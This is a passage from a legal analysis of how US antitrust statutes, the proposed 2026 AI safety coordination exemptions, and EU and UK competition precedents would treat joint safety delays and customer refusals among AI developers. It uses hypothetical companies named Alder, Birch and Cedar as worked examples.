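The agencies withdrew the guidelines, saying they were out of date, and did not replace them. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into possible replacements. According to Just Security, those asking the agencies to address AI safety included the research organizations RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, as well as the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which usually opposes regulation. By early August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI, and in November most of the Chamber's experts were still recommending it.

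The experts who preferred guidance to legislation did so because AI changes quickly and an agency can amend or withdraw its guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute. But guidance, like a review letter, describes only what the federal agencies plan to do. The government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity had the same weakness.

### Existing statutes

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 offers some protection from private plaintiffs. Companies that form a joint research venture notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, and the government publishes a notice. If someone later sues over the venture, the court must apply the rule of reason, and the plaintiff can collect only its actual loss plus interest and legal costs. In the earlier example of a joint delay that cost subscribers $60 million, the developers would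 owe about $60 million instead of $180 million.

But the delay would not qualify for this treatment. The statute excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research or the sale of products that the venture did not create. Alder, Birch and Cedar could register a project to build a test for biological risks, which would limit their exposure if a competitor complained about the test, but they could not register a promise to stop training their own models. Just Security adds that even joint safety research often moves too fast for formal contracts, because an engineer who finds a weakness wants to call a colleague at another company the same day.

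The Defense Production Act goes further. Under section 708, the president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement to meet a threat to national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the purpose, and the government publishes that finding. Companies that act within the agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, including those brought by private parties. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 so that makers and distributors of medical supplies could plan together for the pandemic.

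This is the strongest protection available today, and it could in principle cover a pause. But the government has to sponsor the agreement. In February the Trump administration threatened to use the same statute to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two limits, and it has not been sympathetic to the developers' requests since.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects exchanges of information about cyberattacks, covers only some AI risks. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate a consumer service's terms, which may include much of the distillation done through ordinary chatbot accounts. The definition also leaves out a model that helps someone make a biological virus. The statute does not permit boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

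### A legal requirement, or a state's permission

Developers that obey a law requiring them all to pause are not conspiring, but the law protects only the pause it requires. A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of new frontier models, and officials had reportedly considered 90 days. If Congress made the 30 days compulsory and Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed to wait 90, the extra 60 days would still result from an agreement among competitors.

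Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that state governments can allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. The legal basis is a 1943 Supreme Court decision that the Sherman Act did not forbid California from running a program that kept part of the raisin crop off the market to raise its price. Private companies can share the state's immunity if the state has clearly adopted a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what they do.

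The supervision has to be real. In 1992 the Court denied immunity to title insurance companies that had set fees together, because state officials could veto the fees but had hardly checked them. In 2015 it ruled against a North Carolina dental board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the state. A state board of AI executives would have the same problem. The state would need its own experts to decide whether a model was dangerous enough to justify a pause and when the pause should end.

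The reach of one state's permission is also uncertain. A pause affects customers everywhere, and another state could object that California or New York has no right to restrict what its residents can buy. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so a state that granted such permission should expect a lawsuit.

### What the 2026 texts would exempt

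Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted an exemption in June as an amendment to a much longer House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) allows two or more companies to exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks. Assistance includes software, data and staff. The amendment also allows them to exchange information to coordinate "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, development or training of AI.

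This might not cover the delay itself. Alder and Birch could safely discuss holding back a model, but a customer could argue that a promise to do so goes beyond exchanging information. Latta's bill was probably meant to protect the promise, because it requires companies to notify the government of the "proposed coordinated delay". But the Supreme Court reads antitrust exemptions narrowly, so a careful lawyer would not rely on that probable intent.

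The July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would remove the doubt by allowing companies to "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit AI. For the risks it covers, the bill would largely reverse the rule in the engineers' case by making safety a complete defense to an agreement that suppresses competition.

Both texts cover the same six kinds of risk, with small differences in wording. AI might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might disrupt critical infrastructure or escape the control of the people responsible for it. It might improve itself in a way that makes any of these dangers likely. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran might steal or weaponize it. It might be open to unauthorized access, including distillation, that helps one of those countries or creates another listed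 danger.

Companies would have to meet several conditions:

- They must act only for a security purpose. The July bill defines this as an action of which no more than "an insubstantial part" serves any other purpose.
- Before they start a joint delay, they must tell the government in writing what the risk is and what they plan to restrict. The June amendment requires notice to the attorney general and the FTC, while the July bill requires it only to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division.
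- A company that receives information must have internal controls that limit its use for anything else.
- If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the security purpose alone.

The requirement of an exclusive purpose could cause the most trouble. Suppose Alder's new model fails a biological weapons test, and Alder, Birch and Cedar notify the government that they will all hold back similar models for six months. Alder's chief scientist wants the delay because of the test. Its finance director writes in an email that the delay will also save $300 million in computing costs. Merely noticing the saving does not make it a purpose, but if the email suggests that Alder would not have agreed without the saving, a jury could decide that the purpose was mixed. Alder would then lose the exemption after relying on a defense that, in practice, admits the agreement.

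Because the developers have the burden of proof, judges will also find it hard to dismiss many lawsuits early. A plaintiff who questions the developers' motives will usually get to see their emails before a judge decides whether to dismiss the case. The bill would therefore reduce the developers' risk of paying triple damages much more than it would reduce the cost of defending a lawsuit.

### Refusing a customer

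The exchange of information must not become a boycott, a price agreement or a division of the market. The July bill repeats most of the prohibitions in the 2015 cybersecurity statute, but omits those on exchanging customer lists and future competitive plans. The omission makes sense if developers are to name suspected distillers or discuss release dates. It also means that sharing a customer list wouldn't automatically prove that the companies had gone beyond the exemption.

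Both texts apply these prohibitions only to the exchange of information, not to joint delays and limits. The bill's sponsors and several groups that endorsed it describe its protections against anticompetitive behavior without mentioning this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, said the safeguards against price fixing and market allocation would stay "fully intact", according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Price fixing would remain illegal because it does not delay or limit AI. Whether dividing customers would also remain illegal is less clear. If Alder agreed to serve only hospitals and Birch only universities, each would be limiting its deployment of AI, and they could claim that this made misuse easier to detect.

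A joint refusal to supply customers would probably qualify for the same reason, as long as it concerned a listed risk. The table shows how the two texts would apply to agreements among Alder, Birch and Cedar.

| Agreement | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about accounts distilling their models for a Chinese company | Protected | Protected |
| Hold back any model that could help make a biological weapon | Discussion protected; the promise is doubtful | Protected after notice |
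| Refuse all customers who want to use a model for virus research | Discussion protected; the promise is doubtful | Probably protected after notice |
| Close every account that one of them lists as a distiller | Doubtful | Arguable after notice |
| Slow down so that workers have time to adjust | Not protected | Not protected |
| Refuse to allow mass surveillance of Americans | Not protected | Not protected |

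The developers would have a good case that the bill covers the ban on virus research, since the ban limits the "use" of AI to reduce a biological risk. A vaccine maker that lost all three suppliers could argue that a ban on every researcher was far broader than the danger. But the bill doesn't require a restriction to be proportionate, whereas courts applying the rule of reason consider less restrictive alternatives. The ban's breadth would matter mainly as evidence that the developers had another purpose.

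The bill also does not require companies to limit their own models. If Alder, Birch and a large cloud company decided that Dogwood, the start-up building a rival model, had dangerously poor safeguards, they could notify the Justice Department and agree not to host its model, because that would limit the "deployment" of AI. A court might refuse to read the exemption so broadly, and the companies would have to prove that they were not trying to get rid of a competitor. Still, such an agreement is close to what the gas utilities did to Radiant Burners, and adding a sentence that confines the exemption to the parties' own models would prevent it.

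Dogwood might not learn about the notice. Both texts would require the government to keep notices secret, and officials could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Secrecy is reasonable for the details of an unrepaired weakness, but it is harder to justify for the existence of an agreement among three companies to withhold a product, because customers can't challenge an agreement they don't know about.

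### What officials could stop

Under the June amendment, companies would lose the exemption if the attorney general or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A developer could therefore lose its protection months into a joint pause because officials had changed their minds or been replaced. The text does not clearly state whether companies would also lose protection from customers' lawsuits.

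The July bill gives the power to the attorney general alone, who must go to court to use it. The attorney general could obtain an injunction if the companies failed to prove their good faith and security purpose, or if their action was likely to increase AI security risks overall. An administration that disliked pauses could argue, for example, that an American delay would help China's military get ahead. The increased-risk ground applies only when the government seeks an injunction, so companies whose sincere pause made the world more dangerous would have to end it but would not owe their customers damages.

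Neither text would help the defendants in *Buist* much. The subscribers allege an agreement made by September 2026, and the exemption for joint delays requires notice before the companies act. State antitrust claims would be largely covered, because the definition of "antitrust laws" includes state laws that are consistent with the federal ones. A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law might survive, since that statute also forbids conduct that no antitrust law prohibits.

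### Where the bills stand

Schiff, a California Democrat, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, first tried to attach the exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On July 13 they filed an amendment with nearly the same wording as Latta's. Its text is on the Congressional Record page *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), which opens with an unrelated resolution. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, meaning a senator could call it up but it was not yet under debate.

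Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and members often add or remove provisions at that stage.

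The separate bill has moved more slowly. Schiff and Banks introduced it in the Senate on July 23, and Latta introduced it in the House the same day with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. The Senate referred its version to the Judiciary Committee, as PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) shows, and the House version went to the House Judiciary Committee. The bill was endorsed by Google; the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause; and the America First Policy Institute, which had supported the Pentagon against Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the sponsors' list of supporters. The sponsors described the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese distillation, which is much more popular in Congress than slowing down AI.

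### Whether developers need an exemption

The developers disagree about how much permission they need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in September, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Both could be right, because developers can build and compare safety tests under existing law. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the argument over a waiver has obscured how much joint safety work companies can already do.

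The best case for legislation comes from two lawyers at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. Writing in Just Security, they argue that legal uncertainty deters even cooperation that is probably lawful. Researchers who want to contact another company must ask their employer's lawyers, who cannot give a quick answer, and start-ups have fewer lawyers to ask. They admit that competition and personal rivalries also keep the companies apart. In its endorsement of the bill, the advocacy group Encode AI makes the shrewder point that an exemption would remove the companies' excuse for staying silent.

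That argument supports protecting the exchange of information, and few people seem to object to that part. The paper's argument for protecting delays is different, because a joint delay probably is illegal now and the companies' lawyers are right to worry about it. The paper gives two examples. Several developers might each be willing to give the government 90 days to examine a new model, but not if competitors would use the time to overtake them. Or they might want to offer powerful models only to trusted partners for the first few months, so that Chinese companies cannot distill them. Restricting access would achieve little if only one developer did it and another sold a comparable model to anyone.

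The example about distillation also shows why people distrust the companies. Restricting every good model to selected partners would slow Chinese competitors, but it would also deprive American start-ups of those models while the largest developers kept using them internally. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. The charge fairly describes what a pause might do, whatever the companies intend, because a pause protects whichever developer is ahead.

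One of the Chamber's experts shared this distrust but drew a different conclusion. The major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public, this expert wrote, so the government should regulate frontier AI in advance instead of letting them coordinate. Felstead also prefers a legal requirement, which would apply to every developer, including those that would refuse to join a voluntary pause, and would let officials decide when it ended.

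If Congress prefers an exemption, the Defense Production Act is a better model for the delay provisions than the 2015 cybersecurity statute from which the sponsors borrowed. The 2015 statute protects companies that tell each other about attacks, which seldom harms customers. The Defense Production Act was designed for agreements that do restrict competition, so it requires the attorney general to look for a less harmful alternative, publish the conclusion and let the agreement expire. Under the July bill, Alder, Birch and Cedar could send one confidential notice, begin withholding their best models the next day and continue for years. Congress could require them to renew the notice every 90 days and to publish at least their names and the kind of model they were withholding, and they could still act within a day in an emergency.

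## Hilti's nail guns and Android Auto: safety reasons in European law

The bills before the US Congress would let developers defend a joint delay on safety grounds. European Union law already lets companies defend almost any agreement by pointing to its benefits, although the conditions are hard to meet. It is also much stricter than American law about what a powerful company may do alone.

### What the EU treaty forbids

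Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union corresponds roughly to section 1 of the Sherman Act. It prohibits anticompetitive agreements between companies, including agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Article 102 prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. The European Court of Justice said in *Europemballage and Continental Can v Commission* that the two articles pursue the same aim "on different levels". The European Commission and national authorities enforce both articles and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The rules apply to American developers that sell in Europe.

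A company can be dominant under EU law with a smaller market share than it would need to be a monopolist under American law. EU courts presume dominance at 50%, and in 1978 they found the banana company United Brands dominant with 40 to 45%. Anthropic's estimated 40% of business spending on access to models would therefore be a greater legal risk in the EU than in the United States. Article 102 also covers abuse by "one or more" companies, so three developers of similar size could be dominant together if the market made it easy for them to act as one.

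A dominant company also has more duties in Europe than in America. It may not charge unfair prices, though an American monopolist may, and it may not limit production or technical development "to the prejudice of consumers". United Brands stopped supplying a Danish distributor that had helped to advertise a competing brand. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company cannot cut off a long-standing customer whose orders are normal, and that any response to a threat must be proportionate. A dominant Alder that cut off a start-up for agreeing to join Birch, much as Anthropic cut off Windsurf, would struggle to defend itself under that ruling.

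### Hilti and the rival nails

Hilti, a Liechtenstein company, made nail guns for the construction industry, in which an exploding cartridge drives a piston that drives the nail. The cartridges came in plastic strips that Hilti had patented, but other companies could make nails that fitted the guns. Two British nail makers, Eurofix and Bauco, complained to the Commission that Hilti would not supply some customers with strips unless they also bought Hilti nails. Hilti had also cut discounts for customers who bought rivals' nails, pressed its Dutch distributor not to export strips to Britain, and refused to honor guarantees on guns that had fired other companies' nails. The Commission fined it six million ECU, the currency unit that preceded the euro.

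Hilti said it was protecting the people who used its nail guns. It produced laboratory reports of defects in its rivals' nails and legal opinions that it owed users a duty of care. Eurofix, one of the rivals, answered with a study that found its nails no worse than Hilti's. The Commission noted that Hilti had never complained to the British authorities or written to either rival about safety, and that it had told its salesmen not to put criticisms of the rivals' nails in writing.

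In *Hilti AG v Commission* (1991), the Court of First Instance upheld the fine without deciding whether the nails were dangerous. Hilti's only explanation for not going to the authorities was that doing so would have hurt the two rivals more than its own conduct did. The court replied that if the authorities had banned the nails, the rivals would have lost nothing they had a right to, and if the authorities had refused, Hilti could hardly have gone on making the accusation. Because Britain had laws against dangerous products and officials to enforce them, the court held that it was not a dominant company's job to eliminate products that, "rightly or wrongly, it regards as dangerous". The Court of Justice dismissed Hilti's appeal in 1994.

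This is harsher than the American *Kodak* case, where the jury had to decide whether the company's reasons were genuine. Under *Hilti*, a dominant company with a sincere and even correct fear about a rival's product still has to take it to the authorities. If Alder had 75% of the market and forbade customers to run Dogwood's model alongside its own because it considered Dogwood careless, it would repeat Hilti's mistake. Alder could instead complain to the European Commission, which can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act.

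Hilti refused to sell cartridges to people who bought nails elsewhere, not to people who might hurt somebody with them. The case therefore does not settle what a company may do about the dangers of its own product.

### Android Auto

Android Auto is Google's system for showing smartphone apps on a car's screen. In September 2018 Enel X, an Italian company that ran charging stations for electric cars, asked Google to make Enel X's JuicePass app work with the system so drivers could find and book a charger from the dashboard. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), Google first said the system supported only media and messaging apps. In December it cited security and the cost of building a new template, the software framework outside developers use to make their apps work with the system. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, and an Italian court asked the Court of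 Justice how to interpret Article 102.

Until February 2025 the main precedent was *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home delivery network. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a dominant company must share such a facility only if, among other things, competitors cannot do without it. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) holds that this condition does not protect a company that built its platform for others to use. Refusing an app access to such a platform can be an abuse even if access would only make the app more attractive to consumers. It can also be an abuse if the app's maker stayed in business and grew without access, provided that the refusal could still hinder competition.

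The Court held that where no template exists, a dominant company may refuse to build one if doing so would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible for some other reason. Otherwise the company must build it within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate price.

Google's security argument eventually failed. Google published a template for charging apps in October 2020, which made it difficult to argue that such an app could not be safe. Conventus Law reports that in October 2025 Italy's highest administrative court found no real justification for the refusal, although it ordered the authority to recalculate the fine.

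### A dominant developer that refuses

In an American court, Dogwood would probably lose under the *Novell* test, because Alder lost no money by cutting it off. That would not matter in Europe. Alder sells access to its model so that others can build on it, so Dogwood would probably not have to show that it needs Alder to survive. An authority would not need to define precisely the market that the refusal affects, as Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) points out, but it would still have to define the market that Alder dominates.

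Alder's defense would depend on what it was protecting. If Dogwood had used false accounts to copy the model's hidden reasoning, Alder could say it was protecting its platform's security, but it would have to explain why closing those accounts or limiting their output was not enough. If Alder's reason was that Dogwood might build a dangerous model of its own, *Hilti* would be a strong precedent against it. Anthropic gave that safety reason for restricting frontier research on Claude Fable 5. In Europe, a dominant developer would therefore do better to rely on the theft of its technology than on the danger to the public.

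Alder's ban on virus research would be easier to defend because the danger comes from Alder's own model. The ban also excludes no competitor, which would normally end an American case under section 2. In Europe, a vaccine maker could still argue that Alder was harming consumers by limiting production, or had cut off an established customer without good reason. Alder could cite the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. In its 2009 guidance on dominant companies, the Commission also accepted that health or safety reasons related to the nature of a product can make a restriction necessary, but it warned that setting safety standards is normally the job of public authorities.

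The AI Act would not fully protect Alder. Hilti relied on its legal duty of care, but the court refused to let a company's own reading of product liability law override the competition rules. A ban that exempted laboratories with approved safety procedures would probably be lawful, but a permanent ban on all 5,000 legitimate researchers might not be, especially if Birch was checking its customers without trouble.

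### Meta and the rival chatbots

On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms on which businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp. The new terms, as quoted by the Italian competition authority (AGCM), barred AI providers when AI was the "primary" function on offer, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". A shop could still use a chatbot to answer questions about orders, but from January 2026 rival general-purpose assistants would have to leave WhatsApp, making Meta AI the only one available there.

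Meta justified WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots on capacity grounds. A spokesperson said chatbots had "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support" (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). The Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December 2025. The European Commission had opened its own investigation that month, and in March 2026 Meta let the rivals back in for a fee.

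The Commission thought that charging rival AI chatbots for access to WhatsApp had the same effect as banning them. On June 9 it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for others and previously opened to them, a description that closely follows the *Android Auto* test. The order is provisional and rests on a finding that Meta infringed the rules "at first sight" and that waiting risked irreparable harm. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" that let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

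The Commission published the full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument about technical pressure and its claim that rivals did not need WhatsApp. Italy closed its own case in June because the Commission's investigation now covers Italy. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The main investigation is still open, and the order lasts until it ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

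Meta has a reasonable chance on appeal. The Commission has rarely used this power, and in 2001 a court suspended an earlier order, against the data company IMS Health, within months. The law firm Steptoe argues that the case will depend on whether access is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive. After *Android Auto*, that test seems too generous to Meta, unless the court accepts that Meta opened the connection only for businesses to talk to their customers, in which case assistants would be asking for something Meta had never built for them.

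Anthropic also cited scarce capacity when it cut off Windsurf. A dominant developer that gave that reason in Europe should expect the Commission to ask for capacity figures and to ask why it cut off rivals in particular. A clause giving the developer "sole discretion" to decide who counts as a rival would not help its case.

The EU can also use its Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest platforms without requiring proof of an abuse. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* notes that in July 2026 the Commission used the act to set binding rules for Google on AI assistants' access to Android. The act lets platforms protect their integrity, but only through measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

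### When competitors may agree

European law treats some agreements, such as price fixing, as restrictive "by object", which means that an authority does not have to prove their effects. This resembles the American per se rule, but the companies may still claim an exemption under Article 101(3). They must prove all four of its conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
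- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
- The agreement does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

An agreed slowdown in AI development would be hard to defend, because the EU treaty gives limits on technical development as an example of what it forbids. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler over the tanks of fluid used to clean diesel exhaust. The carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on it. An agreement among AI developers that none would adopt better safeguards than its competitors would be much the same offense.

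A more encouraging precedent is a decision published in 2000, in which the Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine manufacturers with more than 95% of European sales to stop making the least efficient machines. Cheap models disappeared, but buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills. The Commission also counted the benefit to society of less pollution, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost. The American engineers were not allowed to make this kind of argument.

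The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more careful, allowing companies to count benefits to the wider public only to the extent that the product's buyers share in them. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. The guidelines apply this rule to sustainability agreements, which include agreements to protect human rights as well as the environment. They do not mention AI catastrophes, but the reasoning could extend to them, since chatbot subscribers would also be at risk in an engineered epidemic.

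Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar hold back a better model for six months, which costs their 10 million European subscribers a total of €60 million. The EU has about 450 million people, so the subscribers receive roughly one forty-fifth of any benefit to the public. The delay would have to be worth €2.7 billion to the EU public for the subscribers to break even. If the developers feared an accident that would cost €100 billion, the delay would have to reduce its probability by 2.7 percentage points, which is hard to believe. If they feared a catastrophe costing €10 trillion, a reduction of 0.027 percentage points would be enough, but no expert could measure a change that small, and the developers would have the burden of proof.

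The other conditions are easier to meet than they look. Under the guidelines, an agreement can be indispensable when a company acting alone would lose customers to competitors that did nothing, which is why developers want a joint pause. The guidelines also allow competition to stop for a limited period if it recovers fully afterwards. But a developer's lead might outlast the pause, and then competition would not recover fully.

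Under the guidelines, the Commission is unlikely to object to a shared sustainability standard that meets certain conditions, and the general advice on other standards is similar. The process must be transparent and open to all interested competitors, and participation must be voluntary. Participants must remain free to adopt stricter rules, and they may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard needs. Outsiders must have access to the result. The standard must also either leave price and quality largely unaffected or involve companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on membership would make the openness condition hard to meet.

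### Rules that serve the public interest

An agreement can also fall outside Article 101 altogether. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban restricted competition but held that it did not infringe the treaty, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and loyal to their clients. In 2006 the Court applied the same reasoning to a ban on doping in swimming. This is close to the position Justice Blackmun wanted the U.S. Supreme Court to leave open in the engineers' case.

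The engineers would probably have lost in Europe too. Italy once set minimum charges for road haulage through a body made up mostly of industry representatives, arguing that underpaid hauliers would neglect safety. In 2014 the Court of Justice accepted road safety as a legitimate aim but ruled against the minimum charges, because vehicle inspections and limits on driving hours protected the public more directly.

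In December 2023, in cases about football and ice skating, the Court added that *Wouters* does not apply to agreements that restrict competition by object. That probably rules out a joint pause on all new models. A professional body's rule that members must test for biological risks before release has a better chance, if it is proportionate and applies equally to all members. It is uncertain whether a club of developers could adopt such a rule, because the Frontier Model Forum lacks the statutory powers that the Dutch bar had.

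### The United Kingdom

British competition law has nearly the same wording as the EU's, but since Brexit, British courts no longer have to follow new judgments from the EU courts. *Hilti* and *Bronner* still guide them, but they can choose whether to take *Android Auto* into account. A dominant developer that turns away a rival may therefore face less legal risk in Britain than in the EU until a British court decides whether to adopt the newer test.

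The UK is also more generous to some agreements. In 2023 its Competition and Markets Authority said that when it assessed agreements to fight climate change, it would count the benefits to all British consumers, not only those who buy the product. It has not extended this approach to AI. If a regulator applied it to the three developers' delay, it would compare the subscribers' €60 million loss with the whole benefit to the public instead of one forty-fifth of it.
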